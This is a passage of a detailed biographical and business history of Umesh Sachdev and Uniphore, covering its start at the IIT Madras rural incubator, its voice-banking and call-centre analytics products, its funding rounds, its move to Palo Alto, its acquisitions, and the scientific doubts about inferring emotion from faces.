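# Umesh Sachdev: from the IIT Madras incubator to chief executive of Uniphore in Palo Alto

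## Who Umesh Sachdev is, and how Uniphore began at IIT Madras

Umesh Sachdev is an Indian technology entrepreneur and the chief executive of Uniphore, a software company that he and Ravi Saraogi founded in Chennai in 2008 and that he now runs from Palo Alto, California. Uniphore sells large businesses a platform that links their data to AI models and AI agents (programs that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks). It says on its *Our Team* page that it has more than 2,500 business customers. Uniphore is private, so that number, like most figures for its sales and users, comes only from the company or its founders. The company began by making software for people in Indian villages who could not use an English-language internet but could speak into a cheap phone. In 2016, that work put Sachdev on a Time magazine list of young people changing the world.

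Companies like Uniphore raise money by selling new shares to investors in funding rounds, starting with a small seed round and continuing with Series A, Series B and so on. A valuation is the price that a round puts on the whole company, either before the new money comes in (pre-money) or after (post-money). Software as a service (SaaS) is software that the seller runs and customers rent by subscription, whereas older business software was licensed for customers to install. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of current subscriptions, excluding one-off sales.

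Rajan Anandan, an early investor, put Uniphore's 2014 annual recurring revenue (ARR) at $300,000 when he interviewed Sachdev in November 2023 for Peak XV's *Umesh Sachdev & Rajan Anandan on the Making of Uniphore*. *Bridging the gap*, an Outlook Business profile from about 2014, gives revenue of ₹9 crore (90 million rupees, roughly $1.5 million). The revenue figure is higher because ARR counts only recurring revenue, and most of Uniphore's sales in those years were not subscriptions.

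### Singularis and the move to Chennai

Sachdev studied computer science at the Jaypee Institute of Information Technology in Noida, where he met Saraogi. In their second year, they entered a prototype for tracing stolen phones in a contest held by Gemalto, the SIM-card maker. They finished in the top three, according to a 2018 Forbes India profile that one of their investors reposted as naga.farm's *Uniphore*, or in the top five, according to Tholons' *Umesh Sachdev*. A business plan for the same prototype then won the Indian leg of an Intel competition and took them to Berkeley. That experience persuaded them not to pursue further degrees.

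They had set up Singularis Technologies in 2006, while still students. Its software could locate mobile phones within a given area whichever operator carried them, as Ghosh (2020) described it in Fortune India. How well Singularis did depends on who is telling the story. It won contracts from two large state-owned telephone companies, Mahanagar Telephone Nigam and Bharat Sanchar Nigam, according to Punit, in *Banking on the speech interface*. Narasimhan, in *Speech-recognition for customer satisfaction*, wrote that the founders ran it successfully for two years and then did not know how to expand it. (Narasimhan also places their graduation in the late 1990s, when Sachdev was barely a teenager. They graduated in 2007.)

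Sachdev's own account is harsher. In the Peak XV interview he spoke of "two years getting nowhere", and both founders told Forbes India that the technology came too early and that they had not understood marketing or sales. The accounts can be reconciled, since a big public customer may sign a contract and bring in very little money. Although a failed first company makes a better story, founders seldom play down a real success, so Sachdev's version is probably closer to the truth.

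While looking for business for Singularis, the pair met Ashok Jhunjhunwala, a professor of electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a leading engineering university in Chennai. In Ghosh's account, Jhunjhunwala immediately dismissed the phone-tracking idea. Sachdev said their first reaction was "What does he know?" They eventually agreed that they had "a product, not a business", meaning that it worked but had no clear customer who needed it. In the gentler version Sachdev gave Outlook Business, the professor praised their passion for technology, told them they lacked business acumen, and offered them mentors from the university's alumni network.

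The offer came with a place at the Rural Technology and Business Incubator (RTBI), which Jhunjhunwala ran. *Revolutionising Speech Technology* (Mujumdar, 2018) describes RTBI as a non-profit society that gave space, mentors and small sums of money to start-ups with a rural business model. According to Fortune India, start-ups needed "rural or emerging-market relevance" to get in. Sachdev and Saraogi accepted and moved south in 2007. By Sachdev's account, this was their last attempt, and if it had failed, they would have taken jobs like their classmates.

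They joined as project associates under Jhunjhunwala, so Sachdev worked at IIT Madras but never studied there. He did not grow up in Chennai either, although some web biographies say he did. Outlook Business calls the founders "dyed-in-the-wool Delhi boys" who found Chennai's weather cruel and its language unfamiliar.

### The pilot call centre

With Singularis they had built first and looked for buyers afterwards. In Chennai they reversed the order and spent weeks in the villages of Tamil Nadu. People there received text messages but rarely sent them, and they often rang a number and hung up so that the other person would call back and pay. About 95% of Indian mobile subscribers used their phones only for voice, according to Outlook Business. English was also a barrier. Ghosh cites surveys in which only about 4% of the population was literate in English, while Nagaraja Prakasam, a later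 investor, told Punit that 250 million of 1.2 billion Indians, about a fifth, spoke it. By either figure, most Indians could not have used a service that depended on reading or typing English.

As a test, the founders then put up posters in three districts of Tamil Nadu with the number of a four-person call centre that would answer questions on agriculture, health, education, employment and entertainment. Saraogi later said the aim was to learn what information callers wanted and how they carried out transactions, according to *Indian Innovation Machine Language*, a 2016 Outlook Business profile reposted by naga.farm. The centre received more than 10,000 calls in three months. Most of the questions were about agriculture, employment and financial services, and the staff could answer 90% of them by searching the internet.

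Narasimhan writes that the 10,000 calls came "in a few days", which is hard to believe. Over five days, each operator would have had to take 500 calls a day, roughly one a minute, and every question needed a web search. Over three months, the calls come to about 110 a day, or 28 for each operator, which is a reasonable load.

The test was good evidence that villagers had questions whose answers were already online, in a form they could not access. It was weaker evidence that anyone would pay for the service, since neither Outlook Business nor Narasimhan mentions a charge to callers. It also exposed a cost problem, because every additional 28 calls a day would need another operator. The founders estimated that they would need at least 3,000 staff to meet the demand, according to Narasimhan, who does not show the calculation. They concluded that a computer had to answer the calls, in the caller's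 own language.

Sachdev dated Uniphore's incubation at IIT Madras to 23 April 2008 in a post for its tenth anniversary. The company had a team of five in its first year.

### How a phone system of 2008 recognised speech

Speech recognition is software that turns spoken words into text or commands. Telephone systems of the late 2000s generally did it with three components, which engineers had to prepare separately for every language:

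- **A sound model.** The software cuts the caller's speech into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and 10 milliseconds apart, and reduces each slice to a few dozen numbers that describe its mix of frequencies. The sound model holds statistics, drawn from many hours of transcribed recordings, on which numbers each speech sound of the language tends to produce.
- **A pronunciation list.** This spells out every word as a sequence of speech sounds, with extra entries where dialects differ.
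- **A set of permitted phrases.** At each point in the call the system accepts only certain utterances, such as "balance" or "transfer" followed by an amount and a name.

The software then looks for the permitted phrase that best fits the audio. It picks the phrase W with the highest value of P(X | W) × P(W), where X is the numbers from the slices. P(X | W) is the probability of those sounds given the phrase, and it comes from the sound model and the pronunciation list. P(W) is the probability of the phrase itself, which is zero for anything outside the permitted set. A caller who says something outside the set gets a wrong match or a request to try again. Keyword recognition is the most restricted case, with a short list of single words. As Sachdev remembers it, Uniphore started with keyword recognition.

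A new language therefore meant new recordings, a new pronunciation list and new phrases. The recordings also had to suit the conditions of use. In answers to SiliconIndia's *Umesh Sachdev*, he named dialects and background noise as the main difficulties, since Indians might well call from beside a highway. A later project gives some idea of the expense: IISc, the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, received $2 million to collect more than 11,000 hours of speech in nine Indian languages, along with further recordings for synthetic voices. That is about $220,000 a language, more than twice the whole of Uniphore's seed money. (Modern systems that transcribe free speech need far more data than a keyword list does, so the comparison flatters nobody's budget in 2008, but it gives the scale.)

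"To get one word recognized in Hindi or Tamil would take us three months," Sachdev told Peak XV. He was probably remembering the first words in a language, which had to wait for recordings and a usable sound model, both of which later words could reuse. Three months per word cannot have been the steady rate, because a banking menu of forty words would then have taken ten years, and by June 2012 Uniphore was advertising 14 languages and dialects.

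### A transfer of 500 rupees

Sachdev's favourite example in 2016 was a small bank transfer by phone. In an interview with Mathew (2016), *This Chennai engineer is the only Indian among Time Magazines 10 millenials*, he described a housewife in Hyderabad who wants to send 500 rupees to a friend. NDTV's *Umesh Sachdev Is Only Indian On Time's List* (2016) names the friend as Shobha. The steps below follow Outlook Business and a joint press release in which Uniphore (2012) and the American speech company Nuance Communications described their banking service. The handling of Shobha's name follows the usual design for such systems.

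1. The customer dials the bank from any phone. An automated voice greets her and asks her to repeat a phrase.
2. The software reduces her speech to a numerical description of her voice and compares it with a sample that the bank stored when she enrolled. If the two are close enough, she may go on.
3. She says, in Telugu perhaps, "transfer 500 rupees to Shobha". The recogniser matches this against the permitted phrases and extracts an action, an amount and a payee. Names are easy to confuse, so the bank limits the choice to payees she has already registered.
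4. Uniphore's application passes the order to the bank's own computers, which check her balance and move the money.
5. A synthetic voice reads out the result, and a text message follows.

Step 2 is voice biometrics, which checks who is speaking, while speech recognition works out what they said. The comparison yields a score, and the bank has to choose a pass mark. Raising it keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers, especially those with a cold or a bad line. According to the 2016 profile at naga.farm, the check takes under 15 seconds. In the 2012 release, Sunny Rao, who ran Nuance's business in India, called voice biometrics the most secure and cost-effective way to protect rural customers, but the release gives no error rates, so outsiders could not judge the claim.

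### What Uniphore built and what it took from Nuance

According to the 2012 release, the speech recogniser (Nuance Recognizer), the voice check (Nuance VocalPassword) and the synthetic voice all came from Nuance. Uniphore contributed the banking application that tied them together and took responsibility for meeting Indian banking rules. Yet the founders have at times described the technology as wholly their own. Sachdev told Mathew that they were creating intellectual property "which did not exist anywhere in the world".

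According to Opus Research's *Nuance Teams with Uniphore Software Systems to Bring Voice-Based Authentication to Banks* (2012), Uniphore worked with Nuance to tune the voice check, testing how results changed with line quality and connection type. Uniphore's staff also built the links to banks' customer records and transaction systems. Basix Sub-K, which processes transactions for people whom banks serve poorly, was already installing the technology and had to connect it to five Indian banks.

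Nuance's presence in Chennai went back to Uniphore's first months. SiliconIndia's *IIT Madras signs pact with U.S firm* (2008) reported that in July 2008 Nuance signed an agreement with an IIT Madras research group to run pilot projects on campus and help incubate start-ups that would commercialise them. Jhunjhunwala signed for the university, and Nuance was to open a development laboratory there, according to CIOL's *IIT Madras signs MoU Nuance*. Neither report mentions Uniphore, but the agreement was meant for start-ups like it, a speech company that Jhunjhunwala mentored. Research on Indian languages at the university had begun earlier. domain-b's *Intel-IIT venture for speech technology* (1999) describes a speech laboratory that Intel sponsored there nine years before Uniphore existed.

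Uniphore also developed its own technology. It had applied for four patents by about 2014 and had six by 2016, when Narasimhan, in *Umesh Sachdev*, credited it with a voice biometrics product, amVoice. But evidence from 2012 suggests that in the early banking service, Uniphore's skill lay in making another firm's engines work with Indian languages, phone lines and banks.

### VoiceNet, mForce and their customers

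The founders had meant to serve the public directly, as the pilot had done, but that would have required expertise in crop prices, health and banking as well as in speech. They chose instead to sell speech technology to businesses, which would supply the content themselves. Sachdev told SiliconIndia that this was his most critical decision.

The first was Thomson Reuters, which was sending market prices and weather information to farmers by text message. Sachdev and Saraogi read about the service, thought text was a poor choice for people who struggled to read, and messaged the person in charge on LinkedIn. According to Narasimhan, they won the contract after two months of meetings.

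By about 2014 Uniphore had two main products. VoiceNet, which it developed with Nuance, handled the kind of call described above and worked on the simplest phones. Banks used it for transactions, and agricultural companies used it to advise farmers on weather and growing methods. mForce was an app, with little connection to speech, that let field staff such as a lender's agents in small towns fill in forms, scan documents and obtain approvals on the spot, using smartphones and tablets. Outlook Business reported that this paperwork had previously taken a week to ten days. Customers for one or the other product included the Tamil Nadu government, State Bank of India, Axis Bank and the lenders Cholamandalam and Muthoot Finance.

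They paid between 50 or 60 paise (hundredths of a rupee) and ₹5 or ₹6 per transaction, depending on volume, or about one to ten US cents at the time. These prices support the founders' conclusion from the pilot, since an operator taking 28 calls a day would have earned the company between ₹14 and ₹168 a day. They also meant that Uniphore needed enormous volume. If its ₹9 crore of revenue had come entirely from these fees, it would have needed at least 15 million transactions a year. Sachdev later recalled that the company also sold licences and maintenance until 2014, so the true number was probably lower.

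The number of people who used the service is uncertain. Outlook Business wrote that Uniphore's 40 or so customers reached over 2 million end-users. Sachdev, also citing 40 customers, told SiliconIndia that the service had nearly half a million registered users a month, which may be a stricter count. Mathew's figure of more than 500 million in June 2016 is surely a mistake, since NDTV and Narasimhan both gave five million that month.

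### Seed money and the "social enterprise" label

Uniphore started on $100,000, and accounts differ on who provided it. Outlook Business, Punit and The Hindu name three backers: the incubator RTBI, the state-owned National Research Development Corporation (NRDC), and Villgro, a non-profit that invests in companies serving rural India. Outlook Business also counts ₹5 lakh (500,000 rupees, about $12,000 in 2008) of the founders' own money in the total. Narasimhan attributes the full $100,000 to NRDC in August 2008. The Forbes India profile at naga.farm does the same, calling the money a grant, but takes the fact from another website.

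The account with three backers is more convincing, partly because Outlook Business interviewed Villgro's chief operating officer, PR Ganapathy, about the company. NRDC may have put in the largest share, which would explain the shorter version. Whether NRDC's money was a grant or an investment matters because the founders would not have had to give up any shares for a grant.

Uniphore had the backing of a rural incubator and a rural charity, so many people saw it as a social enterprise, a business that exists mainly to do good. Sachdev rejected the term. "I don't think entrepreneurship has a suffix or prefix," he told Outlook Business. He said that the rural market was untapped, that going there was "a business decision", and that the company had broken even in its second year.

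Sachdev gave Punit a slightly different account. He said the incubator supported only rural technology, so the founders came up with speech in local languages as the easiest way to reach villages. By this account, RTBI's entry condition had narrowed their options before they made their business decision. But Sachdev seems to have meant what he said about the motive. The company had gone to the villages for an untapped market, so it could leave them for a better one, and within a few years call centres were offering to pay far more.

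## The turn to call centres and the move to California, 2012 to 2020

Sachdev recalls that American Express made the first of these offers in 2012 or 2013. Uniphore was running a voice pilot for one team there when a second team, which handled call centres, asked for an introduction. Sachdev told Peak XV that he and Saraogi first saw the request as "mission drift", since they had not started the company to serve call centres. When he asked how much American Express would pay, it offered $200,000, which he compared to a year of salaries at Uniphore, and the founders took the work.

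At Uniphore's rural prices, a customer paying ₹6 per transaction would have needed about two million transactions to bring in that much, and one paying 50 paise more than 20 million. (The comparison with salaries is looser. Divided among the 76 employees whom Outlook Business counted in about 2014, $200,000 is some $2,600 each, very little even for Chennai, so the staff was probably much smaller when the offer came.)

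In the 2018 Forbes India profile at naga.farm, the story begins instead with a chance meeting in late 2013. A senior executive of a large, unnamed credit card company let the founders try their software on calls in English. This is probably the same customer. Punit listed American Express among Uniphore's top clients in May 2014, so the deal was made by then.

### auMina, Akeira and amVoice

Uniphore tailored its software to each buyer until 2014, when it began to sell standard products. Saraogi told Mujumdar that the flagship was auMina, speech analytics software that transcribed a call centre's calls and then scored or searched the text. Transcribing a call is harder than recognising a bank order from a short list of permitted phrases, because two people on a call can say anything. With a transcript, the software can check whether an agent read out a required warning, or count how many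 callers mentioned a competitor. According to Jain's *How Uniphore understands, responds to human speech* (2015), auMina scored agents on their knowledge, manner, sales skills and how well they followed procedure. Saraogi said that it also detected emotion. Its main users were call centres, e-commerce companies and media companies, according to Entrepreneur India's *Uniphore raises $51 million in Series C funding*, a 2016 article with a later headline.

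Akeira was a virtual assistant that answered calls before a human did and let callers ask questions in their own words and language. It stayed closest to the founders' original purpose. Narasimhan reported in 2016 that small-town stock traders were using it instead of brokers, and that it also served Jan Dhan Yojana, the Indian government's programme to bring poor households into banking.

amVoice was the voice biometrics product. Banks were the main buyers, but Sachdev told Entrepreneur India that some companies used it to take attendance among scattered staff. The phone's GPS showed where the employee was, and the voice showed that it was the right employee.

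### The case for listening to every call

Sachdev's pitch for auMina started from the recorded message that tells callers their call may be used for quality and training. He asked call-centre managers how many quality auditors they employed and how many calls the auditors could listen to in a day. He said Uniphore could check every call for less than the auditors cost.

Suppose, for example, that a contact centre has 500 agents, and each takes 60 five-minute calls a day. That makes 30,000 calls, or 2,500 hours of talk. An auditor who needs ten minutes to hear and score a call can check about 40 a day, so ten auditors cover 400 calls, or 1.3%. To check every call, the centre would need 750 auditors, more than it has agents. If one call in a thousand contains a serious fault, there are 30 such calls a day, and the ten auditors will find one every two or three days on average.

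The 1.3% is close to the founders' estimate in the Forbes India profile that companies analysed only 1% of the 52 million hours of calls recorded worldwide each day.

The promise to undercut the auditors also limited Uniphore to a low price. If each of the ten auditors costs $400 a month, the software has to process 55,000 hours of calls for less than $4,000, or about seven cents an hour. Uniphore's actual revenue per hour was of the same order. According to the profile, it processed 200,000 hours of calls a day, and about a year later Sachdev put its annual recurring revenue at about $8 million. Even if all of that came from analysing calls, it was about 11 cents an hour.

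The pitch did not mention errors. If software wrongly flags 2% of the calls in the example, it raises 600 false alarms a day, and the ten auditors can check only 400. Neither Jain nor Mujumdar gives an error rate for auMina, but Sachdev told Jain that buyers could test it before a full installation. Uniphore would process 30 to 50 hours of a company's recordings free of charge, then run a pilot on live calls for one or two months. Six pilots were under way in the autumn of 2015, and Sachdev says it was around then or in 2016 that he knew the product would sell.

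### The angel round and the Series A

Uniphore raised about $1 million from angel investors in March 2014. They included Nagaraja Prakasam and other members of the Indian Angel Network, the fund YourNest, and Ray Stata, co-founder of the American chip-maker Analog Devices. According to Ghosh, these investors persuaded the founders to pursue large businesses that could pay more for analysing calls. At the time, however, Prakasam told Punit that the investment continued a theme of "backing inclusive innovations" and talked about farmers and financial inclusion. He may have wanted both. The founders probably needed little persuading, since American Express had already shown them that large businesses were a more lucrative market.

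The Series A came in two steps in 2015. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the IT-services company Infosys, invested in May, and the venture firm IDG Ventures India (now Chiratae Ventures) followed in June. Saraogi said that the new investors wanted Uniphore to expand abroad and to replace licence fees with subscriptions. Sachdev remembers the switch to subscriptions as a condition of the round. In his account, which is much like his American Express story, he asked how much the Series A was, heard $3.5 million, and agreed to switch.

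Switching from licences to subscriptions strains a company's cash because customers pay most of the money for a licence on signing, but spread subscription payments over years. A hypothetical company that signs five customers every January could charge each one either $300,000 for a licence plus $60,000 a year for maintenance from the second year, or $150,000 a year for a subscription.

| Year | Cash from licences | Cash from subscriptions |
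|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| 2 | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $2.1 million | $2.25 million |

If the company spends $1.4 million a year, it makes a profit of $100,000 in its first year of selling licences but loses $650,000 in its first year of selling subscriptions. Annual income from subscriptions overtakes income from licences in the third year, but total cash collected does not catch up until the fifth. With subscriptions, the company also has to pay for servers that customers used to provide, and its sales and support staff have to learn to keep customers as well as win them.

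Sachdev called the conversion Uniphore's "first near death experience". He did not say how much money the company had in those months, so it is unclear how close it came to failing, and in June 2016 Narasimhan still reported that it had been profitable since its second year. But a company with about $2 million of revenue could easily have used up much of a $3.5 million round this way. Sachdev said growth was sharp once the change was complete, in about 2016.

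In 2014, before the conversion, the $300,000 of ARR was only about a fifth of the ₹9 crore of revenue, and transaction fees probably made up much of the rest. A strict count of ARR excludes such fees, even though they may come in every month, because a customer who pays only for use has not committed to paying next year. No source breaks the revenue down, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one because Punit's sources put annual revenue at about ₹10 crore and Sachdev spoke of "a couple of million" dollars.

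The rise to $8 million is 27-fold measured from $300,000, but about fivefold measured from total revenue of $1.5 million.

Narasimhan's figure of around $10 million in revenue for June 2016 is harder to reconcile with Uniphore's later growth figures. The company announced growth of 300% for 2018. If that refers to ARR and took it to $8 million, Uniphore began that year with only $2 million in ARR. One-off sales might explain part of the difference between $10 million and $2 million, but probably not all of it, because the company had just stopped selling licences.

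### John Chambers and the Series B

The investors wanted foreign sales, and as a first step Saraogi moved to Singapore in early 2017 to build the Asia-Pacific business. Uniphore had to develop support for the local language before it could sell in a new country, which slowed expansion but gave it an advantage once it arrived. Ghosh reports that 97% of calls in Thailand were in Thai and 99.5% of those in Vietnam were in Vietnamese. The founders' experience with Tamil and Telugu helped there, though the buyers were now banks and insurers with large call centres.

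North America was the bigger market, and many of Uniphore's customers had their head offices there. Sachdev said Uniphore had been "picking up the pieces" that the Indian branches of these companies were free to experiment with. At a conference in 2016 or 2017 he met John Chambers, former chief executive of the network-equipment maker Cisco, and Chambers decided to invest.

Uniphore (2017) announced the Series B on 30 November that year. Chambers bought 10% of the company with his own money, his first investment in a start-up outside the United States. IDG Ventures and the Indian financial group IIFL also took part in the round. (The text of Analytics India Magazine's *Cisco's John Chambers Buys 10% Stake In Indian Speech Analytics Firm Uniphore* mistakenly names the US India Business Council as the buyer.) Uniphore did not disclose the price, but a person with knowledge of the deal told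 Forbes India that Chambers had paid as much as $4 million. That fits the valuation Sachdev recalls, $34 million or $35 million.

Chambers took the title "Chief Guru". Sachdev remembers him joining the board as part of the round, but Uniphore (2021) announced the appointment only in January 2021. Under his mentorship, Uniphore required its HR manager to interview at least two women for every vacancy. Chambers also taught Sachdev that the chief executive of a company selling to large businesses is always its head of sales.

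Chambers gave his most important advice when Sachdev asked whether he should hire someone to run the business in America. Chambers told him that he had to go himself. "I'm your safety net," Sachdev recalls him saying. "Just come." Sachdev chose Palo Alto because Chambers lived ten minutes away.

He also consulted Jaspreet Singh, founder of the data-protection company Druva, who had made the same move. Singh had given up $8 million or $9 million of revenue from the rest of the world to concentrate on the United States, and had come within six months of running out of cash. Sachdev took the warning about cash seriously and repeated it years later. Unlike Singh, he kept the Asian business going.

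### Six months of cash

Ghosh dates Sachdev's move to 2018. Sachdev places it a little later, about a year and a half after the Series B and six or seven months before the Series C of August 2019. Those intervals are not quite consistent, but they suggest late 2018 or early 2019.

Uniphore then had about $8 million of ARR and less than six months of cash. Ghosh puts its total funding after the Series C at $67 million. Subtracting the Series C and the earlier rounds of known size leaves about $11 million for the Series B and anything else raised in between, so the company had apparently spent most of that $11 million within about 18 months. It had no customers in the United States, and Sachdev describes himself as its only employee there. But the Forbes India profile had reported a research unit in Redmond, near Seattle, at the start of 2018. Either the unit had closed or, more likely, he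 was counting only sales staff.

Sachdev had to find customers, investors and executives at the same time, and each group wanted the others to commit first. American investors would take an unknown Indian company more seriously if it had American customers, while a well-known investor would reassure customers and recruits. Sachdev asked Chambers and alumni of the Indian Institutes of Technology for introductions, then asked each new contact for another name. If a technology chief was not ready to buy, Sachdev might offer a meeting with Chambers.

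Sachdev concentrated on large companies, but he told Peak XV that three times in Uniphore's history a new sales executive had persuaded him to go after smaller customers, whose $100,000 deals were supposed to close in 30 days. These deals took eight months to close, as long as a million-dollar deal, and the product took another eight months to install. Sachdev blamed the product, which Uniphore had built for call centres with a thousand seats or more.

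Annie Weckesser, formerly of Cisco, became Uniphore's chief marketing and people officer in April 2019. Jafar Syed joined in May from NTT Data, a Japanese IT company that was also a Uniphore customer, and Karen Smith followed in June to run sales. On 13 August, Uniphore (2019) announced a Series C of $51 million led by March Capital Partners, an American venture firm, with Chiratae and several others also investing. The money was for research, hiring and sales in North America.

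The round ended the cash emergency and gave Sachdev the American backer he had wanted. Ghosh cites press estimates that the round valued Uniphore at $130 million, nearly four times the Series B figure, though the company would not comment. The new investors received about 28% of the company if that was the pre-money valuation, or about 39% if it was post-money. By January 2020 Uniphore had about 200 employees, twice as many as two years earlier, and six of its eight top managers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Sachdev told Ghosh he expected $100 million of revenue and a valuation above $1 billion by the following year.

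### When the headquarters moved

In its Series B announcement of November 2017, Uniphore gave its headquarters as the IIT Madras Research Park in Chennai. The best date for the move to Palo Alto is 6 December 2019, when Uniphore (2019) announced that it had "opened a new headquarters in Palo Alto", an office of nearly 10,000 square feet with room for 90 people. In the same announcement, Sachdev called it "our U.S. headquarters", so the company may have kept another headquarters in India.

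Ghosh wrote a month later that Chennai was still the headquarters, although Uniphore operated from its American offices. In June 2020 Uniphore (2020) issued a press release from both Palo Alto and Chennai, and DealStreetAsia's *Uniphore raises $260m in Series F round* (2025) still describes both cities as the company's headquarters.

Uniphore has altered old announcements on its website, so the site needs some care as evidence. The PR Newswire version of a December 2017 release names the product auMina, but the copy on Uniphore's site now uses a later name, "U-Analyze". The 2017 Chennai address is reliable, since Analytics India Magazine reported it at the time. Sachdev moved to Palo Alto around the end of 2018, and Uniphore opened a headquarters there in December 2019, though Chennai also kept the title of headquarters.

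## The $400 million round, Emotion Research Lab and Jacada, 2021 to 2023

Three months after Uniphore opened its Palo Alto headquarters, the pandemic closed bank branches, shops and clinics, and their customers phoned instead. In a March 2021 Bloomberg article that Uniphore reposted, Sachdev said the number of people contacting companies online or through call centres had quadrupled. Uniphore's sales had tripled in a year. Over the next eleven months, investors put $540 million into the company, eight times as much as it had raised in its first twelve years.

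### The Series D and the Series E

Uniphore announced its $140 million Series D on 31 March 2021. Sorenson Capital Partners, an American investor in business software, led the round, and Sorenson's Rob Rueckert joined Uniphore's board. Cisco's investment arm, Serena Capital from Europe and Sanabil Investments from the Middle East also invested. According to Uniphore's *Poised to Reach $100M in Contracted Annual Recurring Revenue* (2021), the money was for AI and automation, including new products that would analyse video. Uniphore did not disclose its valuation but spoke of becoming a "decacorn", a company worth more than $10 billion, within a few years. Sachdev told Bloomberg he was starting to look at a stock-market listing, but Uniphore is still private.

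The announcement also said that recent contracts covered 75,000 call-centre agents and 160 million customer contacts a month. That is over 2,100 contacts per agent, or about 100 per working day, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. Either the count includes chats and emails or it describes capacity. Capacity is a fair guess, because Uniphore said the deals "can support" that many agents.

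On 16 February 2022, Uniphore announced a $400 million Series E at a valuation of $2.5 billion (Uniphore, 2022). New Enterprise Associates (NEA), a large American venture firm, led the round, and its venture partner Hilarie Koplow-McAdams joined Uniphore's board. Uniphore planned to spend the money on voice AI, computer vision (software that interprets images), detecting emotion from tone of voice, and expansion in North America, Europe and Asia.

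Uniphore wrote that the round "raises the company's valuation to $2.5 billion", which suggests that the figure was post-money. In that case, the $400 million bought 16% of the company, and an existing shareholder with 10% who bought nothing in the round would have ended up with 8.4%. If the figure was pre-money, the $400 million bought 13.8%.

The round valued Uniphore at $2.5 billion, 25 times the $100 million in annual recurring revenue that Sachdev expected it to reach. It was the largest round ever for a call-centre company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uniphore's $400M funding called largest ever in call center market* (2022). Buyers were paying high prices for speech companies at the time. Microsoft had agreed the previous April to pay nearly $19.7 billion for Nuance, which had supplied the speech engines for Uniphore's first banking service. In Forrester's *400 Million Reasons To Pay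 Attention To Contact Center AI*, an analyst called the round a huge vote of confidence but mentioned having written earlier about "(over)investment" in the field. Uniphore's next round, in 2025, was at the same valuation, according to Inc42's *Uniphore Raises $260 Mn From NVIDIA, AMD, Others*.

### What the acquisitions added

Sachdev had begun buying companies before the Series D. In January 2021 Uniphore acquired Emotion Research Lab, a start-up in Valencia, Spain, for an undisclosed sum. According to Uniphore's *Emotion AI* (2021), the start-up's software read facial expressions and tracked eye movements in live video, and could also estimate people's attentiveness and "essential demographics". Its two founders and their staff joined Uniphore. In a post about the deal, Sachdev argued that business conversations were moving from voice to video, and that software would have to follow faces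 as well as words.

John Chambers told Kerravala (2021), in *Uniphore Acquires Video AI Startup*, that the deal could do for Uniphore what buying Crescendo, a maker of network switches, had done for Cisco. Cisco had been a niche maker of routers and used the combination to overtake larger rivals. Chambers expected Uniphore to use the video technology first in customer service and later in sales. Instead, the main product to come out of the purchase was for sales meetings, possibly because few people turn on a camera to ask about a bill. It was planned for the second half of 2021 but arrived in 2022.

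In July 2021 Uniphore agreed to buy Jacada, an older company with decades of experience in call centres, again for an undisclosed sum. It completed the purchase by 21 October. Jacada supplied a low-code platform, which lets call-centre managers lay out the steps of a conversation on screen without writing much code, and software that guides agents through those steps. By January 2020, NTT Data's Tanvir Khan had told Ghosh that Uniphore's software was already automating the tasks agents must do after each call. But each customer's procedures are different, and Jacada's tool let customers set up their own.

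Three smaller deals followed. Uniphore bought Colabo in April 2022, according to PrivSource's *Uniphore Acquires Emotion Research Lab* (2021), a page that also lists later deals. Colabo made software that extracts answers from a company's documents during a call. In early 2023 Uniphore acquired Red Box, a British company that recorded voice calls and agents' screens for businesses that must keep records, such as banks. The other deal was for Hexagone, a French firm that analysed behaviour from video and language.

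### One call through the combined product

Suppose a television company has charged a customer twice, and she calls to complain. Uniphore (2021) and SiliconANGLE described the products below after the Jacada deal. The software chooses each step as such systems usually do.

A virtual assistant, U-Self Serve, answers first and asks what the caller needs. It turns the reply into text and estimates the probability of each purpose it can recognize, such as a billing dispute or a cancellation. It could handle a routine request itself, but it passes a disputed charge to a human agent, along with what the caller has already said.

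As the agent and customer talk, U-Assist transcribes both sides. It recognises "charged twice" and starts the procedure a manager wrote for duplicate payments: check the account, confirm the two charges, offer a refund. The agent sees one step at a time. If the customer's words or tone suggest anger, the software may prompt the agent to apologise first.

The agent promises a refund by Friday. U-Assist logs the promise, and robotic process automation, which fills in other programs' forms as a clerk would, enters the refund in the billing system. After the call, the software drafts a summary and assigns a category. U-Analyze, formerly called auMina, adds the conversation to the calls managers can search.

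The savings are easiest to see in the work agents do after a call. In a centre that takes 30,000 calls a day, cutting one minute of note-taking from each call saves 500 hours, about as much as 60 agents work in a day. Sachdev described a larger benefit in SandHill's *M.R. Asks 3 Questions* (2021). Early in the pandemic, he said, a big American mortgage company used Uniphore to find out why people were calling. It then retrained its agents and published answers online, and contacts fell by up to 45%. Contacts would probably have fallen somewhat anyway as the initial alarm passed, and Sachdev didn't compare the company with a similar one that didn't use the software.

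### How software infers an emotion from a face

Uniphore put Emotion Research Lab's technology into Q for Sales, an assistant for video meetings that it launched in 2022. According to Uniphore's *Transparency is essential to establishing trust*, the software finds each face, places 200 landmark points on it and measures how they move. It uses these movements to infer happiness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, confusion, sadness or neutrality. It also uses tone of voice and a transcript, and a dashboard warns the seller when someone seems distracted.

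Uniphore has not published the calculation. Systems of this kind usually learn from clips that people have labelled, and give each emotion k a score s_k for every moment of video. They then turn the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_8))

The eight probabilities always add up to 100%, so a system built this way cannot identify a feeling outside its list. It must label an embarrassed buyer as confused, sad, neutral or another category on the list.

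Psychologists have objected to inferring feelings from expressions. In a 2019 paper, researchers at four universities found that people do not express emotion in one universal way and that the meaning of an expression depends heavily on context, Raconteur reported. Lisa Barrett of Northeastern University, who co-wrote the paper, said the findings "call into question the scientific justification" for some emotion AI.

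This matters for how Uniphore tested its software, which was to compare the results with the judgments of people who watched the same videos. Say a buyer frowns 100 times over several meetings. In 30 cases he is displeased, and in the other 70 he is concentrating or trying to read a small slide. If viewers take every frown for displeasure and the software does the same, it agrees with them 100% of the time and is right about the buyer 30% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but no amount of agreement between viewers and software can rule the problem out.)

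In his article, Kerravala suggested that a judge might use video AI to tell whether a witness was nervous or relaxed, "indicating whether the person is honest or not". Even a perfect detector of nerves could not show whether a witness was honest, since honest people are often nervous in court. Uniphore had quoted Kerravala in its announcement of the acquisition.

### Accuracy, consent and privacy

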